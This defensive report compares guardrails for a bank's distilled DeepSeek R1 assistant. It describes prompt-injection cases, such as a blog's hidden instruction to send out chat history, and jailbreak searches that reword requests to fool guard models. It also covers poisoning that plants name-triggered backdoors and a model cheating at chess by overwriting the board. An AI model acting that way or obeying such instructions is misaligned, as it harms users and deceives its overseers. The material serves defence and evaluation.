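Llama Guard 3 did badly even though the researchers gave it a custom category for policy violations. A guard built around fixed harm categories is therefore a poor choice for topic rules, even if it accepts extra categories. DynaGuard also made many mistakes, but the test includes tasks such as counting words and following rules across several turns, so a single topic rule may be easier.

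Qwen3's accuracy fell as policies grew from one rule to more than 40, so the bank should check its topic rule separately instead of adding it to a long conduct policy. Hoover and colleagues similarly asked GPT-4o to judge one rule at a time when they labelled their training data, because general models are best at judging single rules.

Written rules can also prevent some failures on permitted topics. Air Canada had to honour refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. A topic filter would have allowed the conversation, because refunds are a normal subject for an airline, but a guard with a rule against promising refunds might have blocked the offer.

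DynaGuard can also explain which rule a response breaks, and the application can ask the model to try again. This raised another model's accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 57.3% to 63.8%. The bank could use the same method to remove a fund recommendation from an otherwise useful answer about savings.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard can take the same policy. The multilingual test described earlier tested it on regulations, so the bank would have to measure how often it raises false alarms on the bank's topic rule. The application's code has to call whichever guard the bank uses, and Bedrock's compulsory guardrails can't enforce that call.

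### Testing a topic limit

A useful test set for the bank might have 300 ordinary customer questions and 100 messages of each of three kinds: plain requests for investment advice, requests for investment advice disguised as banking questions, and unrelated requests. If the filter blocks none of the 300 ordinary questions, the bank can be about 95% confident that the true false positive rate is below 1%. If it catches 90 of the 100 messages of one kind, its true recall for that kind is probably between 83% and 94%.

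*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) gives a good method for writing the difficult messages. Each should target a single rule without mentioning it, and the lengths should vary. Two employees should label borderline messages independently, since a filter can't apply a distinction that the bank's staff don't agree on.

The bank should report false alarms and misses separately. Lei and colleagues combine them in one score:

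score = 2AR / (A + R)

Here A is the share of permitted questions accepted, and R is the average refusal rate for the two kinds of off-topic question. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS 20B had similar scores, 63.8 and 62.6, but Gemma rejected 26% of permitted questions and GPT-OSS only 1.5%, a difference customers would notice.

### Political restrictions in the weights

Some topic limits come with the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) documents that DeepSeek's own service blocks certain prompts with the error message "Content Exists Risk". Hosting R1 elsewhere avoids these blocks, but its weights also contain restrictions.

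*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) presents 10,030 English prompts, mostly about China, that R1 wouldn't answer properly but that three other models didn't treat as unsafe. In 97.3% of cases, R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer praising China or its government's position. It refused the rest outright.

On the same prompts, the six distilled students refused or gave stock answers only 0.15% to 0.30% of the time, or about 15 to 30 prompts each. Most of these prompts were about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

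*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports a less reassuring result for the 70-billion-parameter Llama student. An automated search, which uses each refused subject to find more, found refusals in all 11 of the paper's categories of politically sensitive topics, including Taiwan, human rights and protests. Llama 3.3 70B, the model the student started from, answered in all 11.

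The results conflict partly because the teams measured different things. Naseh and colleagues measured how often a fixed set of prompts failed, about nine in ten of them from Reddit and Twitter. Rager and colleagues searched for refusals and counted a subject if the model failed on at least half of six requests about it, so their categories don't show how common refusals are. Differences in prompt format or in how the teams ran the model may also have contributed. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) adds some support for inherited restrictions, because the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student skipped its reasoning more often on politically sensitive prompts than on harmful or harmless ones.

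Distillation can easily pass on a topic restriction if the training data contain it. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning samples and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the result. The model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new prompts about Taiwan and also censored answers on other sensitive subjects. Its mathematics and science scores barely changed, so ordinary benchmarks wouldn't reveal such a restriction in a distilled model from an unfamiliar source.

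Storing a model at lower precision can also change which topics it refuses. Perplexity, an AI search company, retrained the 70-billion-parameter student to remove its political restrictions. Rager and colleagues found no such refusals at full precision, but the 8-bit version, which stores each parameter less precisely to save memory, refused 10 groups of topics. Perplexity had been using the 8-bit version in its own service, and fixed the problem by April 2025. An operator should therefore test the exact copy it imports.

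A bank has less reason to worry than a news service, but a customer who asks whether a payment to Taiwan counts as international might still get a statement about Chinese sovereignty. The bank could block the statement with a denied topic, but the customer's question would still go unanswered because a filter can't supply an answer that the model left out.

A filter can still help the application detect the problem. The reasoning trace was empty in 96% of the refusals that Rager and colleagues examined, though only 60% of the responses with an empty trace were refusals. When the trace is empty, the bank's application could get a fresh answer from a second model. If empty traces are common on subjects its customers need, the bank should retrain the student or import a different one.

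## Which risks do these three filters leave uncovered?

Filters for prompt attacks, harmful content and denied topics miss failures that look like ordinary answers. The bank's assistant could reveal another customer's phone number, quote the wrong fee or refund too much money while staying polite and on topic. These failures need other controls, several of which don't filter text.

| Failure | Example | Main control |
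|---|---|---|
| Leaked personal data | The assistant reveals another customer's phone number | Limits on which records it can look up, plus a sensitive information filter |
| Unsupported claim | It quotes a 2% transfer fee when the fee guide lists 1% | Grounding check |
| Broken business rule | It tells an ineligible customer that they qualify for a loan | Automated reasoning check |
| Banned name or phrase | It names a competitor | Word filter |
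| Insecure code | A coding assistant writes an admin page with no login | Security testing and code review |
| Unsafe code in a model file | Loading the file runs a hidden program | Safetensors and file scanning |
| Hidden learned behaviour | The model acts differently when a prompt contains a certain name | Known training sources and tests of the finished model |
| Harmful action | The assistant refunds $3,500 instead of $35 | Permissions on tools |

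### Personal data

Bedrock's sensitive information filter uses a machine-learning model to find 31 built-in types of data, including names, card numbers and passwords. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes two main ways to handle a match. Blocking replaces the whole message, while masking replaces only the sensitive part with a label such as {EMAIL}. Operators can choose different actions for prompts and responses. The bank might mask card numbers in responses but leave them in prompts so the assistant can find the right card.

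Operators can also write patterns for data that the built-in types don't cover. If the bank's customer references consist of "BK" and eight digits, the pattern BK[0-9]{8} will match them.

The filter detects the type of data but not whose it is. A customer's own phone number looks the same as a stranger's, so the bank would have to mask both or neither. Restricting the database lookup to the logged-in customer's records is safer, because the model can't leak records it never receives.

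The masking filter also doesn't check the parameters an agent passes to a tool or the results the tool returns. AWS's guardrail checks at the AgentCore gateway can look for sensitive information in tool calls, but only in five regions. If the operator has turned on Bedrock's invocation logs, they keep the original prompt even when the guardrail masked it, so the bank has to protect those logs separately.

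### Wrong facts, broken rules and banned words

A grounding check compares an answer with a source document. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes two scores, one for whether the source supports the answer and one for whether the answer addresses the question. In its example, a bank's fee guide lists a 23.99% charge for late credit card payments. A customer asks about the card's transaction charge, and the model replies that it is 23.99%. The answer is relevant but ungrounded, because the guide gives that figure only for late payments.

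The operator sets a threshold for each score. If the threshold is 0.7, Bedrock blocks any answer that scores lower. The Classic tier also lowers the score for reasonable inferences and conversational phrases, so the Standard tier suits a customer assistant better. Neither tier can detect whether the guide is out of date.

The grounding check accepts responses of up to 5,000 characters, too few for a long reasoning trace from the distilled student, so the bank should send only the answer to ApplyGuardrail, along with the question and the fee guide. Bedrock's other filters, including prompt-attack detection, skip text marked as a grounding source unless the application marks it for those filters too. A web page used as a source could therefore carry an indirect injection past the guardrail.

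Automated reasoning checks are better for rules with several conditions, such as loan eligibility. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the operator uploads a document, which Bedrock turns into logical rules and variables. Suppose the bank lends only to adults who have been in their job for at least six months. If the assistant tells someone two months into their job that they qualify, the check can prove that the answer breaks a rule and identify which one.

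The logic is exact, but a language model first translates the conversation into variables, and it can make mistakes. The check also ignores anything the variables don't cover. AWS gives the example of a student who plans to submit homework late with a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether the note is fake, the check may approve the plan.

These checks support only US English and don't work with streaming. They also never block an answer, so the bank's application has to decide whether to rewrite it, withhold it or ask the customer for more information.

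Word filters block exact matches, using a profanity list that AWS maintains and up to 10,000 words or phrases that the operator adds, according to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*. Each phrase can have up to three words, such as "guaranteed high returns". A bank that bans its competitor's name should usually apply the rule only to responses, so that customers can still ask about transferring money to an account there.

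### Insecure code

A program can have a serious security flaw without containing any harmful words. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tests whether irrelevant political wording makes such flaws more common. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in finding flaws.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of a system prompt. Some versions described the user as, for example, a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They sent each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts per model. They ran R1's open weights directly, so the filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results.

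With no added wording in the prompt, 19% of R1's code was vulnerable. This rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a relative increase of 43%, or about 8 percentage points, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%.

Each version of the system prompt received only 250 responses. Two sets of that size would differ by this much about 3% of the time by chance, so some differences this large would be expected when comparing 121 versions. CrowdStrike reports several statistically significant effects, including for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but doesn't mention correcting for the number of comparisons. The effects are concentrated on subjects that are sensitive in China, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

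A language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 responses that a person had also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Its 9% error rate is about as large as the Tibet effect, but these errors would create a false effect only if the model scored code more harshly when the prompt mentioned Tibet.

CrowdStrike also tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama student. It says the pattern largely carried over, often with more extreme results, but gives no figures for the student.

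CrowdStrike hypothesises that training R1 to follow Chinese political rules may also have taught it to associate these groups with bad behaviour in general. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately trained the model to write insecure code.

For most operators, the 19% baseline matters more than the political effect, because it applies to everyday prompts. The bank should run security tests on generated code and have a programmer review it before use, whatever the prompt. A sensitive information filter can help with passwords written directly into the code, which are a common flaw. But it can't detect that an admin page has no login, a flaw in the Uyghur community website R1 produced for the researchers.

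### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A student model can also pick up habits that aren't visible in its training data. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that isn't purely numbers in the right format and train a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often says "cat".

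More serious traits can pass the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model that cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces, generated lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

In the 2025 experiments, the trait passed only when teacher and student started from the same base model. For example, an owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The proposed explanation is that training on the teacher's output pushes the student's weights in the same direction as the teacher's, which requires both to have started from the same weights.

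R1's Llama students and its four Qwen students don't meet this condition, because R1 started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. A bank's Llama student could meet it later, though, if the bank trained it on text from another company's customised version of the same student.

Research since then shows that a shared base makes transfer much stronger but isn't always necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models on number lists and counted how many gained a stronger preference than every comparison model. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of Pythia students did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, 14% of students did, with a median gain of 2.5 points. By contrast, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports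 no transfer between larger OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

The training method also matters. Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect comes from LoRA, which trains only added weights, and found no effect in Llama 3.1. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the conclusion about LoRA. In their tests, a student named cats 87% of the time when trained with the smallest LoRA setting, compared with 3% when they trained all its weights on the same 25,800 lists. But more data strengthened the effect, and with far more data, training all the weights also transferred the trait.

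DeepSeek's samples include essays and answers to questions, so number lists are a poor model of them. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary text in *Phantom Transfer*. They prompted Google's Gemma-3 to favour a person, country or religion while giving short answers to everyday instructions, then removed every answer in which a filter found a trace of the preference.

The preference still passed to other model families. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the small R1 student, picked up a preference for Ronald Reagan with a success rate of 74% and for Catholicism with a rate of 40%. Both rates were 0% after training on clean data. Rewriting every answer with another model didn't reliably remove the effect.

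Feng and colleagues point to later evidence that such text keeps subtle signs of the preference, which people and models can often recognise by reading it. If so, this process differs from subliminal learning, but an operator faces the same problem. R1's students could therefore have inherited hidden traits even without sharing its base model. But none of these experiments used R1 as the teacher, so they don't show that it passed any on.

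### Poisoned data that looks harmless alone

An operator that retrains a student to restore its refusals may combine data from several sources. Checking each source separately can miss a problem. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that poisoned examples with little effect alone can create a backdoor once someone adds clean examples of the same kind.

In one experiment, a Qwen3-8B teacher instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. A new student, trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

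The table shows three of their experiments with Qwen3-8B.

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour measured, with the trigger present | Poison only | Clean examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking teacher | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated names for birds | Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat on a task's scoring rule | Gives misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |

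The bird names came from an 1838 book, not from a teacher model, so this effect doesn't depend on a shared base.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation. In the poisoned data, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so the student can't tell which of them goes with German. The clean lists have the same task without German, which leaves the name. Their formula for the strength of the backdoor is:

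L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour with the task and with the name, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), the strength is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%, but adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 3%.

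The evidence comes from two small language models and an image classifier, with data the researchers poisoned themselves. They did not test full retraining of larger models. Still, the finding is a good reason for an operator to test the finished model as well as each dataset. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that identify a source, such as a special prompt template, before mixing the data, but they haven't tested this.

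Testing the finished model can miss a backdoor too, because the tester has to try the right trigger. In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, audits of trained models sometimes detected the hidden preference, but they worked less well when the preference appeared only after a password.

### What a file check can find

The German backdoor would pass Bedrock's import checks. The Safetensors format keeps executable code out of the file, and AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* strongly recommends it over the older Pickle format for imported models. But a learned behaviour is part of the weights, and retraining changes their values but still produces a valid file.

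| Check | What it can find | What it can't find |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors format | Nothing, but it prevents code in the file from running on loading | Learned behaviour |
| File or container scan | Known malicious code and vulnerable software | Learned behaviour, in general |
| Comparing the file's hash with the publisher's | Changes made after publication | Problems already in the published model |
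| Tests of the running model | Behaviour that the test prompts trigger | Backdoors with triggers nobody tried |

A post on AWS's partner blog recommends scanning DeepSeek models with Protect AI's Guardian before importing them. The post lists backdoors and code that runs when a model loads among the threats Guardian detects. "Backdoor" can mean a change in the model's structure or a learned trigger, so the bank should ask the vendor which kinds it has tested Guardian on.

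### Actions taken by agents

When an agent can use tools, the greatest harm may come from its actions. Suppose a customer asks for a refund of a $35 fee, and the model misreads the amount and refunds $3,500. The request is honest and the reply is polite, so a text filter would not block either one.

A permission on the refund tool can stop the payment. Operators can set such permissions with AgentCore's policy feature, which has been generally available since March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Once an operator attaches a set of permissions, AgentCore's gateway blocks every tool call that the permissions don't explicitly allow.

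AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example policy that allows refunds only when the user is John and the amount is below $500. The user's name comes from the login system, not the conversation, so no prompt can change it. The model supplies the amount, but a $3,500 refund would fail because it is over the fixed limit.

A mistaken refund of $350 would still go through. The refund tool could catch this by looking up the fee the customer paid and rejecting any higher refund. Similarly, the chess agents couldn't have overwritten the position of the pieces without permission to change it.

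These permissions cover only tool calls that go through the gateway, according to AWS's security blog. If the bank's agent also has a password for the payment system, it can bypass them, so the bank should give that password only to the gateway.

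## Which filter prevents the most harm in which deployment?

In a public chatbot without tools, content moderation probably prevents the most harm. The prompt-attack filter matters most once an assistant reads outsiders' documents or acts through tools. Denied topics matter most where ordinary advice can do serious damage, such as at a bank. These rankings are partly judgement, because the best published tests were of filters other than Bedrock's.

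A filter's importance here means the extra harm that gets through when the operator removes that filter and keeps everything else.

### A worked example

Suppose the bank's assistant receives 100,000 requests, of which 500 are hostile. A filter on the prompt catches 80% of the hostile ones, which leaves 100. The model refuses 40% of those, which leaves 60, and a filter on the answer catches 70% of those 60, which leaves 18. The rates are invented, but the same arithmetic works with measured ones.

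| Setup | Hostile requests that succeed | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in place | 18 | |
| No answer filter | 60 | 42 |
| No prompt filter | 90 | 72 |
| Model never refuses | 30 | 12 |

Removing the prompt filter would let through almost twice as many additional hostile requests as removing the answer filter, even though its recall is only 10 points higher (80% versus 70%). Both filters would matter less with a more cautious model. If the model refused 90% of hostile requests, removing the prompt filter would let through only 12 more, and removing the answer filter only 7 more.

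With a false positive rate of 1%, the prompt filter also blocks 995 of the 99,500 harmless requests, or about 14 for each successful attack it prevents.

The example assumes that the two filters make independent mistakes, but a cleverly worded request may fool both. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the share of attacks that two filters both miss:

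share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the filters' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The model would comply with 300 of the 500 hostile requests. If the prompt filter misses 20% of these 300, the answer filter misses 30%, and their misses are uncorrelated, 18 requests (6%) get past both filters. With a correlation of 0.44, 42 requests (14%) do. The answer filter still catches 70% of the 300, but only 30% of the 60 that got past the prompt filter.

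| Which filters would flag the request | Independent mistakes | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 168 | 192 |
| Prompt filter only | 72 | 48 |
| Answer filter only | 42 | 18 |
| Neither | 18 | 42 |

The two middle rows show how much each filter matters, because they cover the attacks that only one filter stops. When both filters miss the same attacks, each matters less, even though neither is less accurate.

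### Removing layers from a chatbot

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that research on prompt security commonly recommends layered, complementary safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested how much the layers add by putting seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model that complies easily.

One safeguard was an 8-billion-parameter guard model that checked prompts and answers against a safety policy. The others were two statistical filters on the prompt's wording, two probes that read the model's internal activations, a cautionary system prompt, and a method that sends several altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote. The attack was a genetic search that recombined stock sentences around each of 100 harmful requests and kept the versions that worked best. The search ran three times for each setup.

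| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| All seven | 2% |
| All except the guard model | 57% |
| Guard model only | 3% |

Removing the guard model let through another 55 attacks in every 100. Removing the other six together let through about one more in every 100, which could be chance. This is good evidence for prioritizing a model that judges harmful content, at least against this attacker.

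However, the guard model prevented very little when Alotaibi and Ahmed used a different attacker, a language model that read each reply and rewrote its own prompt. This attacker succeeded in 67 of 300 attempts with no safeguards and in 58 of 300 against the guard. It tried a median of 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search. It reworded requests so that the guard accepted them as harmless, whereas the genetic search's stock sentences looked like a jailbreak. The attacks on the guard probably benefited from prompts that had already worked without it, so the guard may do somewhat better than these figures suggest.

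The researchers repeated the main test on Llama-2-7B, which refuses far more often. One of the probes blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but hardly changed how many succeeded, because the model would have refused nearly all of those 514 anyway. An operator who looked only at the 64% block rate would have thought the probe valuable.

Together, the seven safeguards refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Vicuna refused 8 on its own and 26 with the guard model. The prompts that each safeguard refused on its own add up to only 60. The other 23 were refused only when the safeguards ran together, because some safeguards change the prompt that the model and later checks receive. The combined safeguards also let through more attacks than expected from separate tests. Without the guard model, 57% of attacks succeeded instead of the expected 47%.

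Bedrock's filters mostly block text without rewriting it, so they should interact less. Still, an operator should test the complete guardrail instead of multiplying miss rates from separate tests. The study covers only single-turn jailbreaks on two old models, so its exact figures won't apply to a distilled student.

### Removing layers from an agent

The most relevant test for agents is of LlamaFirewall, which Meta released as open-source software and uses in its own products (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025, *LlamaFirewall*). It uses PromptGuard 2 to scan incoming text for attacks, AlignmentCheck to check whether the agent's reasoning has drifted from the user's goal, and CodeShield to scan generated code for insecure patterns.

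Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives the example of an agent planning a beach holiday. A travel blog contains a hidden instruction to summarise the user's chat history and send it to another website. PromptGuard 2 may detect the instruction and drop the page. If it doesn't, AlignmentCheck can stop the agent when its reasoning turns from planning the trip to collecting the user's data.

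*LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) summarises Meta's results on AgentDojo, the set of simulated agent tasks that Liu also used.

| Checks in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 17.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 only | 7.5% |
| AlignmentCheck only | 2.9% |
| Combined system | 1.75% |

Removing AlignmentCheck from the combined system would raise the attack success rate by almost 6 percentage points, while removing PromptGuard 2 would raise it by just over 1. These estimates assume that CodeShield had little effect on these attacks, which seems likely because it checks only code. If AlignmentCheck and PromptGuard 2 made independent mistakes, about 1.2% of attacks would have succeeded. More than that succeeded, so the two filters probably miss some of the same attacks. The combined system also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed from 47.7% to 42.7%.

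None of Bedrock's three filters compares what the agent is doing with what the user asked for, as AlignmentCheck does. A distilled reasoning model writes out the reasoning that such a check needs, but the bank would have to send it to a separate model. Meta ran AlignmentCheck on Llama 4 Maverick, a large model, so the check costs more and takes longer than a small classifier.

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) put two other filters around a GPT-4o agent. One removed unnecessary private data from what the agent sent to tools, and the other removed suspicious instructions from what the tools returned. Both filters used a language model to rewrite the text, with the user's task as context.

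| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% |
| Filter on data sent to tools | 18.2% | 70.0% |
| Filter on tool results | 0.0% | 74.1% |
| Both filters | 0.0% | 58.4% |
| Prompt injection detector | 8.0% | 41.5% |

When the filter on tool results was in place, adding the other filter prevented no further attacks, and the agent completed about 16 fewer tasks in every 100. Used alone, the other filter cut successful attacks by more than two thirds, so testing it only that way would have made it look useful.

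Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that the zero doesn't prove safety, because AgentDojo and similar benchmarks use weak attacks. They propose stronger attacks that adapt to the defence. In *Who Guards the Guard?*, Quincozes, Souza and colleagues tested their own version of the two filters on 42 new attacks, using four guard models, and on average 50.6% of the attacks succeeded. Many involved file paths, web addresses or oversized inputs that broke explicit rules, which ordinary code can check more reliably than a language model.

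A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent is completing fewer of its tasks. In *CT0* (2026), one guard cut successful AgentDojo attacks from 16 of 64 to 4, but it also cut completed harmless tasks from 23 of 32 to 13. With a second guard, only 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 harmless tasks. Fixed text patterns stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent finished only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without a guard.

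### Product comparisons and their publishers

Many comparisons of filters come from companies that sell or distribute them. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, Meta found that 3.3% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded with PromptGuard 2, compared with 13.7% for its closest competitor, ProtectAI. Liu's independent test, described earlier, also put Meta's detector far ahead of ProtectAI's on AgentDojo, which makes Meta's result more believable. But PromptGuard 2 let through 7.5% of attacks in the layered test, more than twice the 3.3% Meta reported, so a product's score can vary even on the same benchmark. Different thresholds may explain the gap.

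*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), which Red Hat published in October 2026, compares Jev decision models with Red Hat's own guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency. Companies use decision models for jobs such as detecting hallucinations and routing agents' requests. Red Hat has an interest in its own guardrails doing well and in companies using guardrails at all, because it sells OpenShift AI, a platform for running AI models that can also run guardrails (Geada, 2026, *Deploy NeMo Guardrails on Red Hat OpenShift AI*).

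*Decision model benchmark* (Bennett, 2026) compares eight decision models, including Jev, for the monitoring company Arize. The tasks are hallucination detection, language model evaluation and agent routing, so the bank couldn't use a good score on them to judge how well a model detects prompt attacks.

Fiddler, which sells guardrails, tested several products on public jailbreak and toxicity data, which vendors may have trained on. *The Most Comprehensive AI Guardrails Benchmark Is Here* also comes from a seller, Guardrails AI, but the company has released the dataset and code so that others can check the results.

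The bank can use these comparisons to choose which products to try, though Waibl and colleagues' independent comparison of 33 systems is a better starting point. The bank still has to measure what each filter adds to its own model.

### Ranking the three filters

The main question for each deployment is who might be hostile. Anthropic distinguishes direct attacks, in which the user is the adversary, from indirect ones, in which the user is trusted. A public chatbot mostly faces direct attacks, while an internal assistant mostly faces indirect ones. An agent that serves the public can face both.

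| Deployment | Most important | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot without tools | Content moderation | Denied topics | Prompt attacks |
| The bank's public chatbot | Denied topics | Content moderation | Prompt attacks |
| Internal assistant that reads company documents | Prompt attacks | Content moderation | Denied topics |
| Agent with tools | Prompt attacks | Content moderation | Denied topics |

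**Public chatbot.** When a chatbot has no tools, a jailbreak does harm only through the answer it produces, and content moderation can still stop that answer. A prompt-attack filter can't catch a plain request for a phishing email, because the request contains no attack to detect. The evidence for putting content moderation first is fairly good. The guard model provided most of the protection in Alotaibi and Ahmed's main test, and DeepSeek's moderation system greatly reduced R1's unsafe answers to plain questions and jailbreaks. The second attacker's success against the guard is a reason to keep the prompt-attack filter as well.

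Ranking denied topics above prompt attacks is a judgement call. Ordinary users go off topic far more often than they write jailbreaks, but most off-topic answers do little harm.

A topic filter could prevent a lot of harm at the bank. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 requests ask for investment advice, the model would answer 90% of them, and the filter catches 80% of those. Removing the filter would let through 720 more answers, ten times the number of attacks that the prompt filter prevented in the first example. The topic filter therefore prevents more harm unless an average successful attack does at least ten times as much harm as an average piece of bad advice.

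The figures are invented, but Lei and colleagues found that small Llama models rarely refuse off-topic questions, which supports the assumption that the model would usually answer. Blocking a phishing email also prevents less harm, because a scammer can use a private copy of the distilled model. A different operator, such as a children's homework service, might reasonably keep content moderation first.

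For an internal assistant, the prompt-attack filter probably prevents the most harm. Employees are less likely than strangers to attack their own company's assistant, but they may ask it to summarise a supplier's PDF that contains a hidden instruction, and this filter is the only one of the three designed to catch that. It must check retrieved documents to do so, which on InvokeModel requires input tags around them. If only trusted staff can write the documents, the filter prevents much less harm, and content moderation may matter more.

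There is strong evidence that prompt attacks hidden in documents work. They succeeded in more than half of Zhou and colleagues' test cases, against both Llama 3.3 and the distilled model based on it. Ranking content moderation above topic restriction is a judgement. Harmful answers can hurt staff or expose the company to complaints, while an off-topic request, such as one for a recipe, mostly wastes a little computing time. A company whose staff might rely on the assistant for legal or medical advice should rank topic restriction higher.

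**Agent with tools.** The prompt-attack filter prevents the most harm here because an injected instruction can make an agent send money or data. It should check tool results as well as users' messages. The AgentDojo tests support this, although most of them used fixed attacks. Content moderation and denied topics prevent much less harm, since a request for a fraudulent transfer can be polite and on topic. It is very uncertain which of those two prevents more.

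Operators should set tool permissions before adding any of the three filters. Those who can afford one more check should consider something like AlignmentCheck before a topic filter, because it can detect an unrequested payment without having to identify the text that caused it.

### Measuring a filter's importance

An operator can replace these rankings with its own measurements. The easiest way on Bedrock is detect mode, in which a guardrail reports what it finds without blocking or changing the text. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives an example of this mode in which a violence filter set to High strength reports a detection with Low confidence.

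If the bank runs its content filter once in detect mode at High strength, it can count the Low, Medium and High confidence ratings to work out what each strength would have blocked.

To measure importance, the bank can send a labelled set of attacks through a private test copy of the assistant:

1. Put every filter in detect mode and replace real tools with harmless imitations.
2. Send each attack and let the model answer it.
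3. Record which filters flagged the prompt or the answer.
4. Have someone judge whether the answer or the attempted action was harmful.
5. For each filter, count the harmful results that it alone flagged.

The final count measures how much the filter matters on that test. The bank can get it from a single run, without switching off one filter at a time. But a fixed set of attacks can't imitate a person who changes tactics after being blocked, so the bank should also have someone attack the assistant with its filters switched on.

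A language model can do much of the work of judging whether attacks succeeded, but its labels need checking. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the automatic judge refused to rate 240 of 8,003 responses, mostly ones where the attack had worked. Counting those refusals as "safe" would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for most setups. A person then reviewed 618 responses, chosen to include the hardest cases, and counted 494 successful attacks, compared with the automatic judges' 402.

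Real traffic is the best source for measuring false positives but a poor one for measuring misses, because hostile messages are rare. In the worked example, a random sample of 1,000 prompts that passed the first filter would contain only about one hostile request. The bank therefore needs to add its own attacks, written in its customers' languages. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) reports that guardrails gave different scores under identical policies in English and Farsi. Pakzad's organisation, Mozilla.ai, offers an open-source tool for swapping guardrails.

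**Sample size.** If a filter misses none of 50 attacks, its true miss rate could still be about 6%. The upper limit p, with 95% confidence, comes from this equation:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a filter misses none of n test attacks, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is roughly 3/n, provided that limit is small. Getting the limit below 1% takes about 300 attacks with no misses, or more than 450 with one miss.

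The attacks used to test a filter have to differ from one another. Quincozes and colleagues combined fixed rules with a language-model guard and saw no successful attacks in 228 runs. Those runs repeated only 19 different attacks, which would justify an upper limit of about 15% on the attack success rate, not 1%. When the researchers froze the system and wrote 42 new attacks, 23 succeeded. That exceeded even the 15% limit, which applies only to attacks like the original 19, and the researchers had built the rules around those.

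The system was supposed to send suspicious text to the language model, but according to its logs, none of the new cases triggered that step in 744 runs. An operator should log which filters ran on each request, because otherwise a filter that never runs looks much like one that runs and finds nothing wrong.

The bank can watch for updates to AWS's filters by sending the same few hundred attacks and harmless messages through its guardrail every week and comparing each verdict with the previous one. It should run the set twice at the start to learn how often verdicts change by chance. A sudden rise in changed verdicts suggests an update, and the bank can then repeat the full test. It should also add new attacks regularly, since a filter can keep a perfect score on old attacks while missing newer ones.

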